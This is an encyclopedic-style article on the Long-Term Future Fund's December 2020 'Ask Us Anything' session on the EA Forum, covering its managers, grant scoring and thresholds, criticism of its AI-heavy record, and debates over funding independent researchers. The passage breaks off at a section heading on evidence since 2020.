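# The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 "Ask Us Anything" on the EA Forum

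## The fund, its managers and the question session

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that collected donations from the public and made small grants, mostly to people trying to prevent catastrophes that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence received the largest share. The LTFF was one of several funds under EA Funds, then a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Donors who did not want to pick charities themselves could choose a fund, such as one for animal welfare, and let its managers pick. The LTFF was the fund for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

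The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund answered questions from anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, from Friday 4 to Monday 7 December 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) titled the thread *Ask Us Anything!*, after the "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) sessions common on internet forums. The fund had started in 2017, when few others paid for AI safety work. It has since closed, as its managers announced in 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

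### A small fund next to a very large one

In 2020 the LTFF took applications in three rounds a year, usually about 50 per round. The fund managers, a small part-time committee, scored the applications and recommended those whose average score cleared a threshold. CEA then checked that a charity could legally make each grant before paying it.

The fund gave out modest sums in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) payout page reports $488,350 to 13 grantees. The September round came to a little under $400,000, including four grants made outside the normal schedule, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) page gives $505,000 for the last round. These add up to about $1.4 million, the same total the managers give for the year in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report. One manager told questioners that the fund usually granted about $1.5 million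 a year.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder in the field. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, wrote in the thread that it very rarely made grants below about $300,000, a sum that the LTFF's whole annual budget would have covered about five times. A researcher's request for $30,000 to fund a year's work was too small for Open Philanthropy. Ordinary donors were a poor alternative, because gifts to individuals are not tax-deductible and many donors disliked backing individuals or very new groups. CEA had set up the legal arrangements to turn tax-deductible donations into grants to individuals, so the LTFF could fund people whom hardly anyone else would. Habryka thought the committee was suited to judging them because its members had wide networks and could gather references quickly.

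Without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he wrote, much more of the LTFF's money would go to established organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was a newer funder that worked alongside wealthy donors such as the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists Habryka among the people who also recommended grants there in the second half of that year. So the managers had a fairly good idea of what other funders were doing when they chose their niche.

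### The people who answered

Nick Beckstead still managed the fund alone at the end of 2017. A committee replaced him in 2018, and almost at once a forum commenter named Dunja asked its first chair, Matt Fallshaw, how people with no research record could judge research proposals. Dunja argued that a funder of vaccine research would send each proposal to scientists who work on vaccines, and that AI research deserved the same. Fallshaw replied that he had picked the team for intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that it would consult experts when it lacked the necessary expertise. He stepped down in 2019, when EA Funds (2019) announced changes to its committees.

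By December 2020 the fund had five managers, all volunteers. Matt Wage chaired the committee. The grants he wrote up that year included $50,000 to the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for a voting method that lets people back as many candidates as they like. Helen Toner had been on the committee since at least early 2019, when she recommended a careers workshop on AI governance. In November 2020 she wrote up a project on AI in the courts. Habryka led LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and had earlier run the effective altruism movement's main conferences.

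Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal had just joined. Gleave, a former quantitative trader, was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on technical AI safety at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a small nonprofit that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. She also summarised papers for a newsletter on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Each had served one trial round, Gleave in March and Bergal in July, before the fund announced their appointment in its September 2020 report. Wage had looked for people with backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, partly because another manager, Alex Zhu, had left early in the year.

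The appointments partly met Dunja's objection, but the committee still had no formal peer review. When Bergal recommended $30,000 for a study of whether pulses of light could shake viruses apart, she wrote that she had largely deferred to colleagues in physics and biological risk. Advice from experts she happened to know was weaker than what Dunja had asked for.

Drawing managers from such a small field also created conflicts of interest. The two largest grants of the September round, $75,000 each, went to the new managers' workplaces, CHAI (Gleave) and AI Impacts (Bergal). Neither manager took part in the discussion or vote on the grant to their own workplace.

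Jonas Vollmer was the other person who regularly answered questions in the thread. He had recently become head of EA Funds after advising the LTFF, and he answered as an adviser. He was responsible for the strategy of all the funds but was not one of the LTFF's managers, as he said at the start of several replies. Beckstead and Nicole Ross also advised the committee.

This line-up had changed by late March 2021. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere, 2021) listed Bergal as chair, with Habryka and Gleave also on the team. Wage had become an adviser and Toner had left.

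### Why the managers invited questions

Much of the distrust went back to a single round in April 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The fund had received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 after applications closed, and the managers had reopened applications for two weeks to find uses for it.

The list included $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel that teaches scientific reasoning, as prizes at two mathematics olympiads. Habryka argued for this grant at length. He wrote that many of the people he most respected in the field had entered it through the book, and that olympiad contestants were bright and had not yet settled on a career. He also admitted that he did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of the applicant's team, which he called the weakest link in the argument.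 The largest grant was $150,000, with no conditions, to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, who work on personal grants rather than as employees of a laboratory, university or nonprofit. One of his reasons in each case was that he learned a lot about AI safety from talking to the person. He mentioned in the write-up that he had co-founded a company with one of them.

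Donors understandably balked at these grants, which had very little "legibility", the managers' word for how easily an outsider can see from public information why a grant made sense. Outsiders had to take Zhu's word for what he learned in conversation. One questioner in 2020 remembered a "high density of critical comments" under the 2019 report and had shared the suspicion at the time. They had since come to think well of quite a few of the grants they had doubted, and concluded that moderately informed donors are badly placed to judge such grants quickly.

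When asked in the thread about the fund's biggest mistake, Vollmer said that some of the April 2019 grants "weren't good" and that some, but not all, of the criticism had been correct. He would not say which grants he meant, because public criticism could hurt the recipients. He thought the fund's main failure on conflicts of interest was poor communication, and that donors in 2019 had seen conflicts where there were none or where the fund had handled them properly. He recalled one case that the fund may not have handled well. Outsiders could not check any of this because he named no one, but it was still a fairly frank public answer from the head of EA Funds.

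In a survey earlier in 2020, EA Funds asked donors how likely they were to recommend the LTFF to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the low scores came from donors who were satisfied themselves but whose friends had no interest in longtermism, so the average is a poor measure of donors' own satisfaction. In their comments, some donors were surprised at how many grants went to AI, some asked about conflicts of interest, and some wanted more grants to established, reputable institutions. Adam Gleave added that many donors were disappointed that the fund did not support any work on climate change. He thought the LTFF's biggest problem historically had been unclear messaging, especially to new donors.

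One cause was that the EA Funds website had been suggesting a default split of each donation among the funds, so people could support the LTFF without having decided to. EA Funds changed the form so that donors had to choose. It also added a climate fund, run by another organisation, and Vollmer emailed the donors who had complained to tell them about it.

At least one questioner was not satisfied, because the first sentence of the fund's web page still named AI and pandemics side by side. By this person's quick count, AI had received over half of all the money the LTFF had ever granted and about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received five grants worth $114,000. The sentence saying that grants had mostly gone to AI came some 1,500 words further down. Vollmer answered that few people applied for money to work on pandemics, and that playing the subject down might reduce applications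 further. The questioner thought that informing donors mattered more than attracting applicants. This seems right, at least for a page used to raise money. Vollmer agreed with many of the questioner's points and said that improvements were on the way.

The Long-Term Future Fund had promised an AMA with its new team in its September 2020 report, along with a published description of its grantmaking process. It said it wanted to be more open about how it made grants, partly because donors and applicants had asked for this. The managers were also considering what they called active grantmaking, which meant advertising the work they wanted to see instead of waiting for applications.

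### The November round

Habryka posted the report on the latest grant round on 3 December, and Gleave posted the invitation to ask questions less than an hour later. Anyone who wanted to question the managers about specific decisions therefore had new ones to refer to, although the managers asked people to post comments on individual grants under the report.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) announced ten grants worth up to $355,000 in total, and one more of up to $150,000 outside the normal schedule. Three times as many people had applied as in the previous round, and the managers scored twice as many applications as good. They attributed the increase mostly to better publicity, particularly through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

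The $150,000 was for Richard Ngo, who had left an engineering job at the AI company DeepMind to write a doctorate at Cambridge on how far the development of human intelligence is a guide to that of artificial general intelligence. He had applied too late for university funding, and the grant saved him a year's wait. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of AI alignment as an independent researcher. In his write-up, Habryka called this the grant he was most excited about, but said he did not fully understand her research agenda. He had relied on references from researchers at two institutes and a few independent researchers, almost all of whom thought her approach worth pursuing. Maximilian Negele got $3,579 to study how long universities, foundations and Catholic orders tend to survive, to help judge whether a charity could hold money for centuries.

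Despite their new openness, the managers made one grant anonymously, which they had never done before. A doctoral student in AI safety, whose university paid too little to cover a new laptop, received up to $40,000 and did not want a personal write-up. Since donors could not judge the grant for themselves, the committee asked Rohin Shah, a well-known safety researcher with no tie to the fund, to review it, and he found it clearly good enough. The managers then asked readers whether they should make anonymous grants at all.

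### How the session worked

For an earlier AMA in December 2018, the Long-Term Future Fund (2018) set aside about four hours of one afternoon for its committee at the time to answer questions. The 2020 session ran for four days and drew about 150 comments, including questions, answers and the arguments that followed. In the invitation, the fund suggested subjects, including complaints, and directly asked people why they would or would not donate. Gleave, Bergal, Habryka and Vollmer did most of the answering.

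The managers answered as individuals, and said so often. Bergal stressed that her list of projects she was reluctant to fund was a "personal take", and that the LTFF funded many things that at least one manager thought weren't good enough. Gleave attached a similar warning to his list of work he wanted to see more of. Nothing in the thread committed the fund to anything, and on several subjects the managers contradicted each other in front of the fund's donors. An agreed statement would have been easier to quote, but would probably have hidden most of these disagreements.

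At least one long question arrived after the four-day session had officially ended, and several members of the team still answered it. But when Habryka was asked to expand on a remark in his April 2020 report, he replied that he needed a few more days to do the subject justice. When someone later asked for news, he explained that he had written "a long rant", shared it with his colleagues and judged it unfit to publish. He had tried to edit it, but the fund kept changing faster than he could revise it, so he had decided to wait until things settled down.

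## What the managers looked for and where they set the bar

### How the vote worked

The five managers decided on each application by averaging their scores. The scale ran from −5 to +5, where 0 meant a project would make no difference and a negative score meant it would do harm. Gleave said that in late 2020 an application needed an average of 2.5 to be funded, and that the managers considered anything from 2.0 upwards good.

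For example, suppose the five managers score an application 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 2.6, and the applicant gets the money. If all five give it 2.4 instead, the application fails, even though four of them now rate it higher. If the scores are 5, 2, 2, 2 and −2, the average falls to 1.8, so one manager's low score blocks a grant that another's high score would otherwise have secured.

Vollmer called the voting system "near-optimal" because a keen minority could get a grant through as long as the others did not much object. This is true only within narrow limits, since even when one manager gives the full 5, the other four must average almost 1.9, which is close to the score the managers called good. A single opponent has more power, because after one vote of −5 the others must average nearly 4.4. Gleave was less sure that the balance was right. He wondered whether the managers should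 seek more consensus or fund anything that at least one of them was excited about, and suggested looking back at grants on which their scores had differed widely.

One questioner asked how often the fund gave grants to people moving into AI safety and to independent researchers. Vollmer gave only an overall acceptance rate of about 15 to 30%, excluding obvious rejections. The managers initially rejected about 40% of applications as out of scope or clearly too weak, so perhaps 9 to 18% of all applicants got a grant. Polishing an application did little to improve its chances. Vollmer first suggested spending 30 to 60 minutes on an application if the project was already well thought out, then corrected this to one to four hours.

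### Why applications failed

Habryka said that most rejected projects had little to do with the long-term future. His example was a request to fund a local charity that helps people recycle more. Many such applications read as if the applicant had sent the same text to lots of funders.

Bergal's most common objection to the other applications was that the project would not matter enough for the long-term future even if the applicant did it well. Less often, she saw too little evidence that the applicant would do it well. Many projects had no particular fault but were not as good as others the fund could support.

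Her more specific reasons mostly concerned the idea. An applicant might want to answer a question that she thought unimportant, or choose a poor method for a good question. Some proposed work that didn't address a problem's real bottleneck, or writing for readers who would probably not take it well. When she doubted the applicant, it was usually because their earlier research on similar topics was weak, or because the project needed exceptional skill and nobody whose judgement she trusted could vouch for them. This answer won her $75 in CEA's *EA Forum Prize* as one of the best comments of the month.

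An applicant's prestige did not make up for a poor fit with the fund's goal. Vollmer recalled that the fund had turned down experienced professionals and a professor with tens of thousands of citations. Their proposals were often excellent, he wrote, but seemed designed for some other goal, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if they were also among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

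The last reason on Bergal's list was that several people had reported bad experiences with an applicant who wanted to do movement building (recruiting people to effective altruism or longtermism). In a later discussion, Bergal confirmed that the fund had sometimes rejected projects because of what someone said privately about the applicant, and had kept this from the applicant to protect the source. People might well stay silent without that protection, but it also prevented applicants from correcting false reports.

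Bergal set a lower bar for able people who wanted to find out whether they were suited to AI safety. When a physicist asked how the fund would judge someone with no record in the field, she said she didn't expect one, and that some of the fund's most valuable grants paid for smart people to switch from other subjects. She looked at whether their work was impressive for their own field, asked their referees, and gave a lot of weight to the proposal and to her own impression from talking to them. If the person turned out to be good, she reasoned, she had in some sense "paid for a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". That overstates the return, since some of these people would have entered the field anyway and other funders would have to pay for the rest of their careers, but a few months' salary is still a small price for finding out whether someone is suited to the work.

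### What they were reluctant to fund

Gleave was wary of people and organisations that wanted to gain influence first and do good with it later. He made exceptions if they had a clear plan for using it, or if he trusted them unusually highly. He thought many think tanks and academic centres make this mistake because they rely partly on trading in prestige. He was torn, since it was hard to see how the world would solve some of its major problems unless somebody gained influence. But donors have little way of knowing whether a person who promises to be useful later will keep the promise.

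Gleave also disliked movement building that brought in more people at the expense of quality or diversity. People tend to recruit others like themselves, so the early members of a small movement shape it for a long time. When he ran student groups, he assumed that bigger was always better, but he no longer did. He was happy with Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI risk, which the LTFF supported, even though it reached a mass audience, because most viewers had only come across terrible articles on the subject and a good explanation was unlikely to put them off. Habryka counted both of Gleave's concerns among the five things that most often put him off a grant.

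Bergal's own list started with general scientific and technological progress. She wanted a strong case that an advance would do more to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, than to speed up everything else. She was also reluctant to fund work on climate change, because the evidence she had seen suggested it was unlikely to threaten humanity's existence and many others already worked on it. She might still fund research that could change her mind. Gleave broadly agreed, but was open to neglected work on extreme climate risks. The last item was self-improvement, such as materials to help longtermists with their personal problems. Bergal knew people who did this well but expected most proposals to be poor.

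### Projects that could do harm

A questioner had the impression that the managers thought many projects would be actively harmful, and asked which kinds they meant. Bergal listed six:

- work that speeds up a dangerous technology without speeding up safety work even more
- a team that takes over a subject or a coordinating role and does it worse than the next person to come along would have
- careless dealings with policymakers, which could turn them against longtermism or lead to bad decisions that are hard to reverse
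- movement building that gives a bad first impression of longtermists
- projects likely to attract controversy or bad press
- failed first attempts that make the next attempt harder, such as a clumsy campaign in high schools that leaves parents suspicious of anyone who tries again

Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, thought it was a red flag that people worried so much about the wrong team occupying an area. He said big companies often start projects with imperfect teams and move people elsewhere if it goes badly. He thought charities found this harder because everyone expected them to last forever, and that larger organisations running several projects might solve this. Bergal replied that the problem was fairly rare and mostly arose in work with policymakers or in movement building. She thought the shortage of projects with any real chance of success was a more serious limit.

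Vollmer worried that the list would scare off the wrong people. He encouraged applicants to try risky projects anyway if they thought carefully about such risks, listened to criticism and talked to others in their field. He wrote that he had made harmful mistakes himself and had learned from them.

Bergal, by then chair of the fund, later confirmed that her bar was much higher for projects that dealt with policymakers than for research on policy. She could think of only three grants for projects dealing with policymakers in the previous year. She feared that a clumsy project might turn an important issue into a partisan one, or that later groups would feel obliged to work through that project. For borderline cases she relied heavily on people who worked in policy. They disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so an applicant's chances depended a great deal on whom Bergal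 asked.

### What they wanted more of

Asked where they wanted more applications, one manager listed several little-studied subjects, including how information security affects AI development and how likely extraterrestrial life is. In another answer, the committee called the longtermist community too narrow, with too few historians, too few members outside Europe and North America, and too many introverts. Vollmer suggested hiring research assistants for academics and paying universities to release them from teaching.

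Gleave wanted to buy more time for people who were already doing great work on poor pay. His rule was that if he would be happy to pay someone $Y a year to do the same work independently, and their employer pays them $X, the fund should be happy to pay the difference, $(Y−X), as long as the person has a good plan for the money. With invented figures, if he would fund a researcher at $80,000 and a university pays her $55,000, the fund could add $25,000 for things like a better computer, a cleaner or savings to fall back on. He did not want longtermists to compete in buying luxuries, but he thought many people underestimated what their time was worth.

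The rule makes sense for a single grant, because the fund gets a productive person's extra hours without paying a whole salary. But if many people relied on it, employers would have less reason to raise pay themselves.

Gleave also wanted more applications in biosecurity, which covers preventing pandemics and biological attacks. He was about equally excited by an extra grant in biosecurity and one in AI, mainly because longtermists had neglected biosecurity more than AI.

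### The dispute over AI and pandemics

The fund's record was hard to reconcile with this stated preference. AnonymousEAForumAccount, the donor who had counted 19 times as much money for AI as for pandemics, also found that pandemics ranked low even among the fund's smaller interests. Forecasting projects had received 2.5 times as much, and rationality training more than four times as much. Open Philanthropy, which also prioritized both AI and biosecurity, had spent only about $1.50 on AI for each dollar on biosecurity. The donor asked why almost all the LTFF's managers had a background in AI if the fund meant to treat the two areas equally from now on.

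Gleave answered that the fund chose from the applications it received, and that the mix "certainly doesn't represent" the managers' ideal. Scores varied more among applications on the same subject than between subjects. He had not thought very deeply about how to rank the subjects, because the ranking seldom changed a decision. Vollmer had also pointed to the lack of applications.

These answers explain only part of the gap. Elsewhere in the thread, Gleave said the fund had recently received "a reasonable number" of biosecurity applications, though far fewer than for AI, and had accepted a relatively low share of them. Many were for vague plans to raise awareness. So the managers' judgements had also shaped the mix of grants, perhaps rightly. The donor doubted that waiting for better applications would help, because few effective altruists worked in biosecurity and established institutions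 such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were unlikely to apply to a fund this small.

They also argued about whether the page's opening sentence or the later one about AI described the fund better. Gleave thought both were accurate, since the first described the fund's aims and the second described its record. He guessed that most new donors cared more about the aims, because they were choosing between this fund and others for entirely different causes. If an outstanding biosecurity organisation applied in the next round, it might receive most of the money, and donors would have known to expect that only from the first sentence. The donor suggested rewriting the opening to leave out pandemics, say that many grants so far had gone to AI, and welcome applications on other subjects.

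*Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023) still introduced the fund with the old sentence about AI and pandemics. *Closing the LTFF* says that by 2026 the fund's work had become mostly about AI risk in practice. Donors in 2020 would therefore have predicted the fund's future better from its record than from its stated aims.

### Checking grants afterwards

CEA required all grantees to submit progress reports on how they had spent their money. If someone applied for a second grant, the managers evaluated the first in detail. Otherwise, Gleave said, they reviewed past grants only informally, mostly those that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly.

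He wanted something more systematic, but many grants were too small to justify a full evaluation of each. The managers would have to pick a sample, and the right sample depended on its purpose. They should study grants they had disagreed about or would like to repeat if they wanted to improve their own decisions, and grants that donors had criticised or that involved possible conflicts of interest if they wanted to hold the fund accountable. Because evaluation took a lot of time, he expected the fund to examine only a small share of its grants at first.

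The commenter MichaelA asked whether the managers predicted the results of grants so that they could later check their predictions. They did not, although they sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea. Habryka had tried hard to use forecasting at LessWrong and doubted it was worth the time for the fund. It took him at least five to ten hours to write a set of forecasts that helped him assess LessWrong's performance, and getting five "relatively disagreeable people" to agree on exactly what to predict also took a long time. At that rate, forecasts for the eleven grants of the November round would have taken him 55 to 110 hours.

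MichaelA replied that the managers did not have to agree. Each could predict whatever seemed useful, and they could ignore any question that turned out to be badly worded. Vollmer suggested an even simpler forecast of how excited a trusted outsider would be about the grant in twelve months, on a scale from 1 to 10. This would avoid most of the work that worried Habryka, but it would test the managers against another person's opinion rather than the project's results. Vollmer hoped to try quick forecasts on about half of all grants, while Gleave would have limited them to some of the larger ones.

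Gleave also thought the scores already provided much of the benefit of a forecast, because the managers could compare the scores with later results. A later account of the scoring casts doubt on this.

### The bar after 2020

In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained the Long-Term Future Fund's thresholds to donors in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*. One manager, the "principal investigator", now assessed each application and scored it first, and the others could add their own scores. The scale still ran from −5 to +5, and the average score still decided whether to fund an application. But managers scored carefully only when an application was close to the threshold, because they mainly wanted to know whether it would pass. A 4 and a 5 both meant yes, and the difference between them was little guide to which project would turn out better. If the managers already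 scored this way in 2020, their scores were a poor substitute for forecasts.

Zhang and Parikh put the threshold at 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when they wrote. Gleave had given a figure of 2.5 in December 2020, so the fund probably lowered its bar between then and November 2022. However, comparisons over time are unreliable, as Gleave had warned. Between March 2022 and March 2023, mostly while the threshold was 2.0, the fund accepted 263 of 878 applications, or 30%.

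The bar rose to 2.9 because the Long-Term Future Fund was short of donations while applications were plentiful and good. To show donors what more money would buy, the fund published invented grants modelled on real applications. With about $5 million for six months, it could return to a bar of 2.5 and pay, for example, $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests. At a bar of 2.0, it would make an $85,000 grant to someone whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results. If the fund had only $100,000, some managers and advisers would have refused to spend any of it on biosecurity, which suggests that not all of them were as even-handed between the two subjects as Gleave.

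Zhang also described a common borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research or read up on catastrophic risks. Such people showed real interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional. He thought most of them would have passed with the bar at 2.0 and narrowly failed at 2.5. They are similar to the people Bergal had been keen to let test their fit, so raising the bar by half a point could exclude many of them.

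Some of the LTFF's managers later set up the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which adopted the same scale and averaging. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives its threshold as "likely" between 2.5 and 3. It also lists a danger that Bergal did not, "safety-washing", or making dangerous AI look safer than it is.

In a November 2024 post, the Long-Term Future Fund described its bar through lightly fictionalised cases at or just below it, without giving a number. They ranged from $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to work at weekends on making language models easier to interpret, to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems behave. One reader enjoyed the post but complained that it did not reveal which projects had passed.

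## Whether to fund independent researchers

Ten of the eleven grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2020 report went to individuals. The other, for $32,660, went to the Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning, which runs workshops for science students. In the "Ask Us Anything" thread, a commenter named JackM asked why the fund gave mostly to individuals when the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds, had given only to organisations in its latest round.

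Habryka's main reason was that Open Philanthropy rarely made small grants, which left a gap. He added that judging an organisation takes somewhat different skills from judging a person or a small team, and that the managers were better at judging people. Gleave largely agreed. He said that interest in longtermism had grown rapidly over the previous decade, so there were many talented people but few organisations able to train them. Animal welfare was a more mature field, he said, and he guessed that campaigners gain more than researchers from having an organisation's name behind them.

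Most of these ten people were not going to work alone. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's write-ups, four were doing or starting doctorates, three planned to work with established researchers, and one planned to work on a project of a new legal research organisation. The other two were Kosoy and Lee Sharkey. Sharkey received $44,668 to spend the year before his doctorate on ways to monitor the inner workings of AI systems while they run. So the managers' disagreement about long-term independent work affected only a few grants in this round, though Kosoy's was the second largest.

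### Whether people do good work alone

Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently. He suspected that most independent researchers would be more productive in organisations, which offer structure and mentors. Before funding someone to work alone for the long term, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. He valued LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, as places where independent researchers could exchange ideas. But he still thought working alone was much worse than having a job, especially for anyone who might later want a conventional career.

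He was happy to provide bridge funding, which supports someone for a limited time until an organisation can hire them. Firing people hurts morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time, so employers sensibly avoid applicants who might turn out either excellent or poor. A funder can take that risk instead. After some months of paid research, the applicant has work that the next employer can use to judge them.

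The commenter Linda Linsefors objected that there were too few jobs. She argued that even entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was only weak evidence that someone could not do the work. Bergal agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave mostly agreed, and said he often saw extremely talented people rejected from PhD programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. But if organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

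Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers now had more support than those founders did. She wrote that an organisation is in a way "just a crystalized collaboration of previously independent researchers". She also thought fierce competition for jobs was unhealthy because people would chase whatever looked good on an application.

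Her example shows that some people can do good work without a mentor, but it doesn't show that many can. People who tried and failed are hard to count because they founded no organisations. The successful ones went on to build organisations, which also counts slightly against her argument.

Habryka thought that much of the intellectual work on the long-term future suited individuals or small teams, each with their own grant. He compared this to academic funding, which lets many people explore many directions. The argument is strongest when nobody knows which approach will work, because a funder can back twenty ideas at once, while an organisation usually hires for a few. Kosoy's grant is an example, since not all of her referees considered her approach the most promising. However, Habryka wrote that he had always found it very hard to find AI safety researchers he was excited about, and he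 did not take the shortage of jobs to mean that there were plenty of strong candidates.

According to Gleave, some of his colleagues, whom he did not name, thought independent researchers were generally more productive than employed ones because universities and company laboratories reward the wrong things. Two of the November grants illustrate the concern. Bergal recommended $9,798 for Mrinank Sharma, a doctoral student at Oxford, to study the effects of lifting COVID-19 restrictions. She doubted that the research would do much for the long-term future, but it was an unusually good way to build credibility in machine learning at the time. She was also excited to let Ngo leave engineering to work full-time on the philosophy of AI. People on personal grants face less of this pressure, at least until they need to impress a funder to get more money.

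### What happens when the grant ends

One questioner had seen few people receive a second or third grant, and feared that researchers would return to safer work in academia or established organisations. Habryka shared the worry and said the fund had not found a great solution.

Gleave said the fund was happy to renew grants if the person had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. His examples were Robert Miles, first funded in April 2019, and Joe Collman, first funded that November. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) report on the September round lists $60,000 for Miles's videos on AI safety and $25,000 for Collman's research on "debate", a proposed way to make AI systems safer. Gleave expected most grants not to be renewed, because many paid for a career change or a one-off project.

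The bar for renewals also tended to be higher because the fund practised hits-based giving. This means backing many projects that may well fail in the hope that a few large successes justify the total cost. Suppose one in five newcomers turns out to be an excellent researcher, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Funding all five makes sense if the one success is worth more than five grants. A year later the fund knows much more about who is excellent, and it no longer has a good reason to fund the other four.

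The managers did little to help grantees find their next funder. With permission, they sometimes passed applications on to other donors. Gleave had considered "demo days", where start-ups present to investors, but was not sure there were enough potential funders to make them worthwhile. Habryka was trying to get better at predicting which projects other funders would support in the long run, and at helping those projects reach that point.

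Independent researchers could also apply for academic grants through a virtual research institute, which manages the money for them. The commenter gavintaylor, a board member of one such institute, said they usually charged much less than universities and could also act as formal employers, which helps with healthcare and benefits. But he said academic funders might still turn down people without a doctorate or publications. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, calculated that for his own project in the United States, he would be worse off with an institute, even before paying its fees.

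Even a simple personal grant could involve paperwork that an employer would normally handle. One grantee in Brazil told the Long-Term Future Fund that CEA staff had thought it reasonable to pay tax on the grant, as many grantees did. The grantee consulted a tax lawyer and learned the grant was exempt.

### Why the fund did not back larger organisations

Gleave was willing for the LTFF to be a new organisation's main funder for several years, if the budget allowed. Habryka said it usually would not, because funding three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have cost $1.5 million, almost everything the fund gave out. He did not want to give up the smaller grants for that, although supporting organisations was one of the most promising uses he saw for extra money.

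He also doubted that the managers could oversee them. If a group they had backed grew to a budget of $1 million a year, they could not evaluate its work well enough to justify funding all or even half of it. Their quick process worked for small projects, and for established organisations that other funders were already examining. He preferred that the LTFF back projects early and let others take over later, as a venture capital firm does.

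Gleave agreed that the process was too light for large grants but was more optimistic about changing it. The fund could split into two teams, one for small grants and one for large ones, or EA Funds could create a separate fund for established organisations. He wanted to work more closely with about 10% of applicants, particularly organisations that would depend heavily on the LTFF. The managers had turned down about a third of these because they were not excited about the organisation's current direction, but a funder with time to give strategic advice might have been right to support them.

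The fund managers were asked how they would spend $1 billion if they could not pass it to other grantmakers. Habryka said he would first pick the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each at least $10 million to build "an exoskeleton" of support around themselves. He would spend perhaps another $100 million over ten years on LessWrong and the EA Forum, including money for researchers who worked mainly on those sites and evaluated each other. His other ideas included $100 million in prizes for people who had done great good, $40 million for grants like the LTFF's, and possibly a large newspaper. He warned that these were random guesses and that some were probably dumb.

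Gleave would first have given trusted longtermist organisations as much as they could plausibly use in ten years. He thought even those that did not seem short of money could achieve 10 to 20% more by spending twice as much on their staff, for example on assistants and homes near the office. He would have been selective, because too much money can attract the wrong people and free an organisation from answering to donors. He also suggested giving $10–20 million to the Center for Election Science and investing in AI start-ups to gain influence over them, perhaps through a board seat.

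These answers fit their views on independent work. Habryka looked first for people to fund, and Gleave for organisations. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, since a researcher who spends $10 million on support staff has more or less founded an organisation. But the two differed on who should decide on the work. Habryka would have left that to the researcher, while Gleave was looking for a board and leaders he could trust with unrestricted funding.

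### Gleave's forecast

Gleave expected the LTFF to eventually give a smaller share of its grants to individuals. He thought most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff adequately. More applicants would let them hire better people, but not necessarily more people. If organisations kept growing at this rate, he expected them to start growing faster than the "talent pipeline", the supply of people who want to work in the field. His median guess was that this would happen in three to seven years, between late 2023 and late 2027.

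Suppose the organisations start with 100 posts. After six years they have about 177 if they grow by 10% a year (100 × 1.1⁶), and about 483 if they grow by 30% (100 × 1.3⁶). The number of new posts each year matters more to applicants. It rises from 10 in the first year to about 16 in the sixth at 10% growth, and from 30 to about 111 at 30% growth.

Suppose 30 good newcomers arrive every year. At 30% growth, the organisations can hire all of them from the start. At 10% growth, they don't create 30 posts in a single year until the thirteenth year, and if the number of newcomers also grows by 10% a year or more, there are never enough new posts for them. Gleave's forecast therefore depends on how fast the number of newcomers grows, but he gave no figure for this.

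Ozzie Gooen argued that some organisations could grow much faster. Because money was short and there was only one large funder, founders designed organisations to be efficient when small, as he had done. He imagined a group of engineers managing data on biological risks, which could usefully spend $10–100 million a year. Gleave agreed that more large funders would help, but thought new research fields were particularly hard to expand, because people learn research through something like an apprenticeship. He pointed out that technology start-ups grow quickly, but they don't have to teach each new employee to program. He doubted that freeing up senior researchers' time could do more than double the growth rate.

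Gleave thought the best option for most additional newcomers was a doctorate on any AI topic with a good supervisor, followed by a job in AI safety, though the field would have to wait three to five years for them. Gooen disliked this solution. He thought that AI programmes were often decent, but that graduate school in other fields could be long and demoralising and sometimes caused lasting psychological harm.

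### The evidence since 2020

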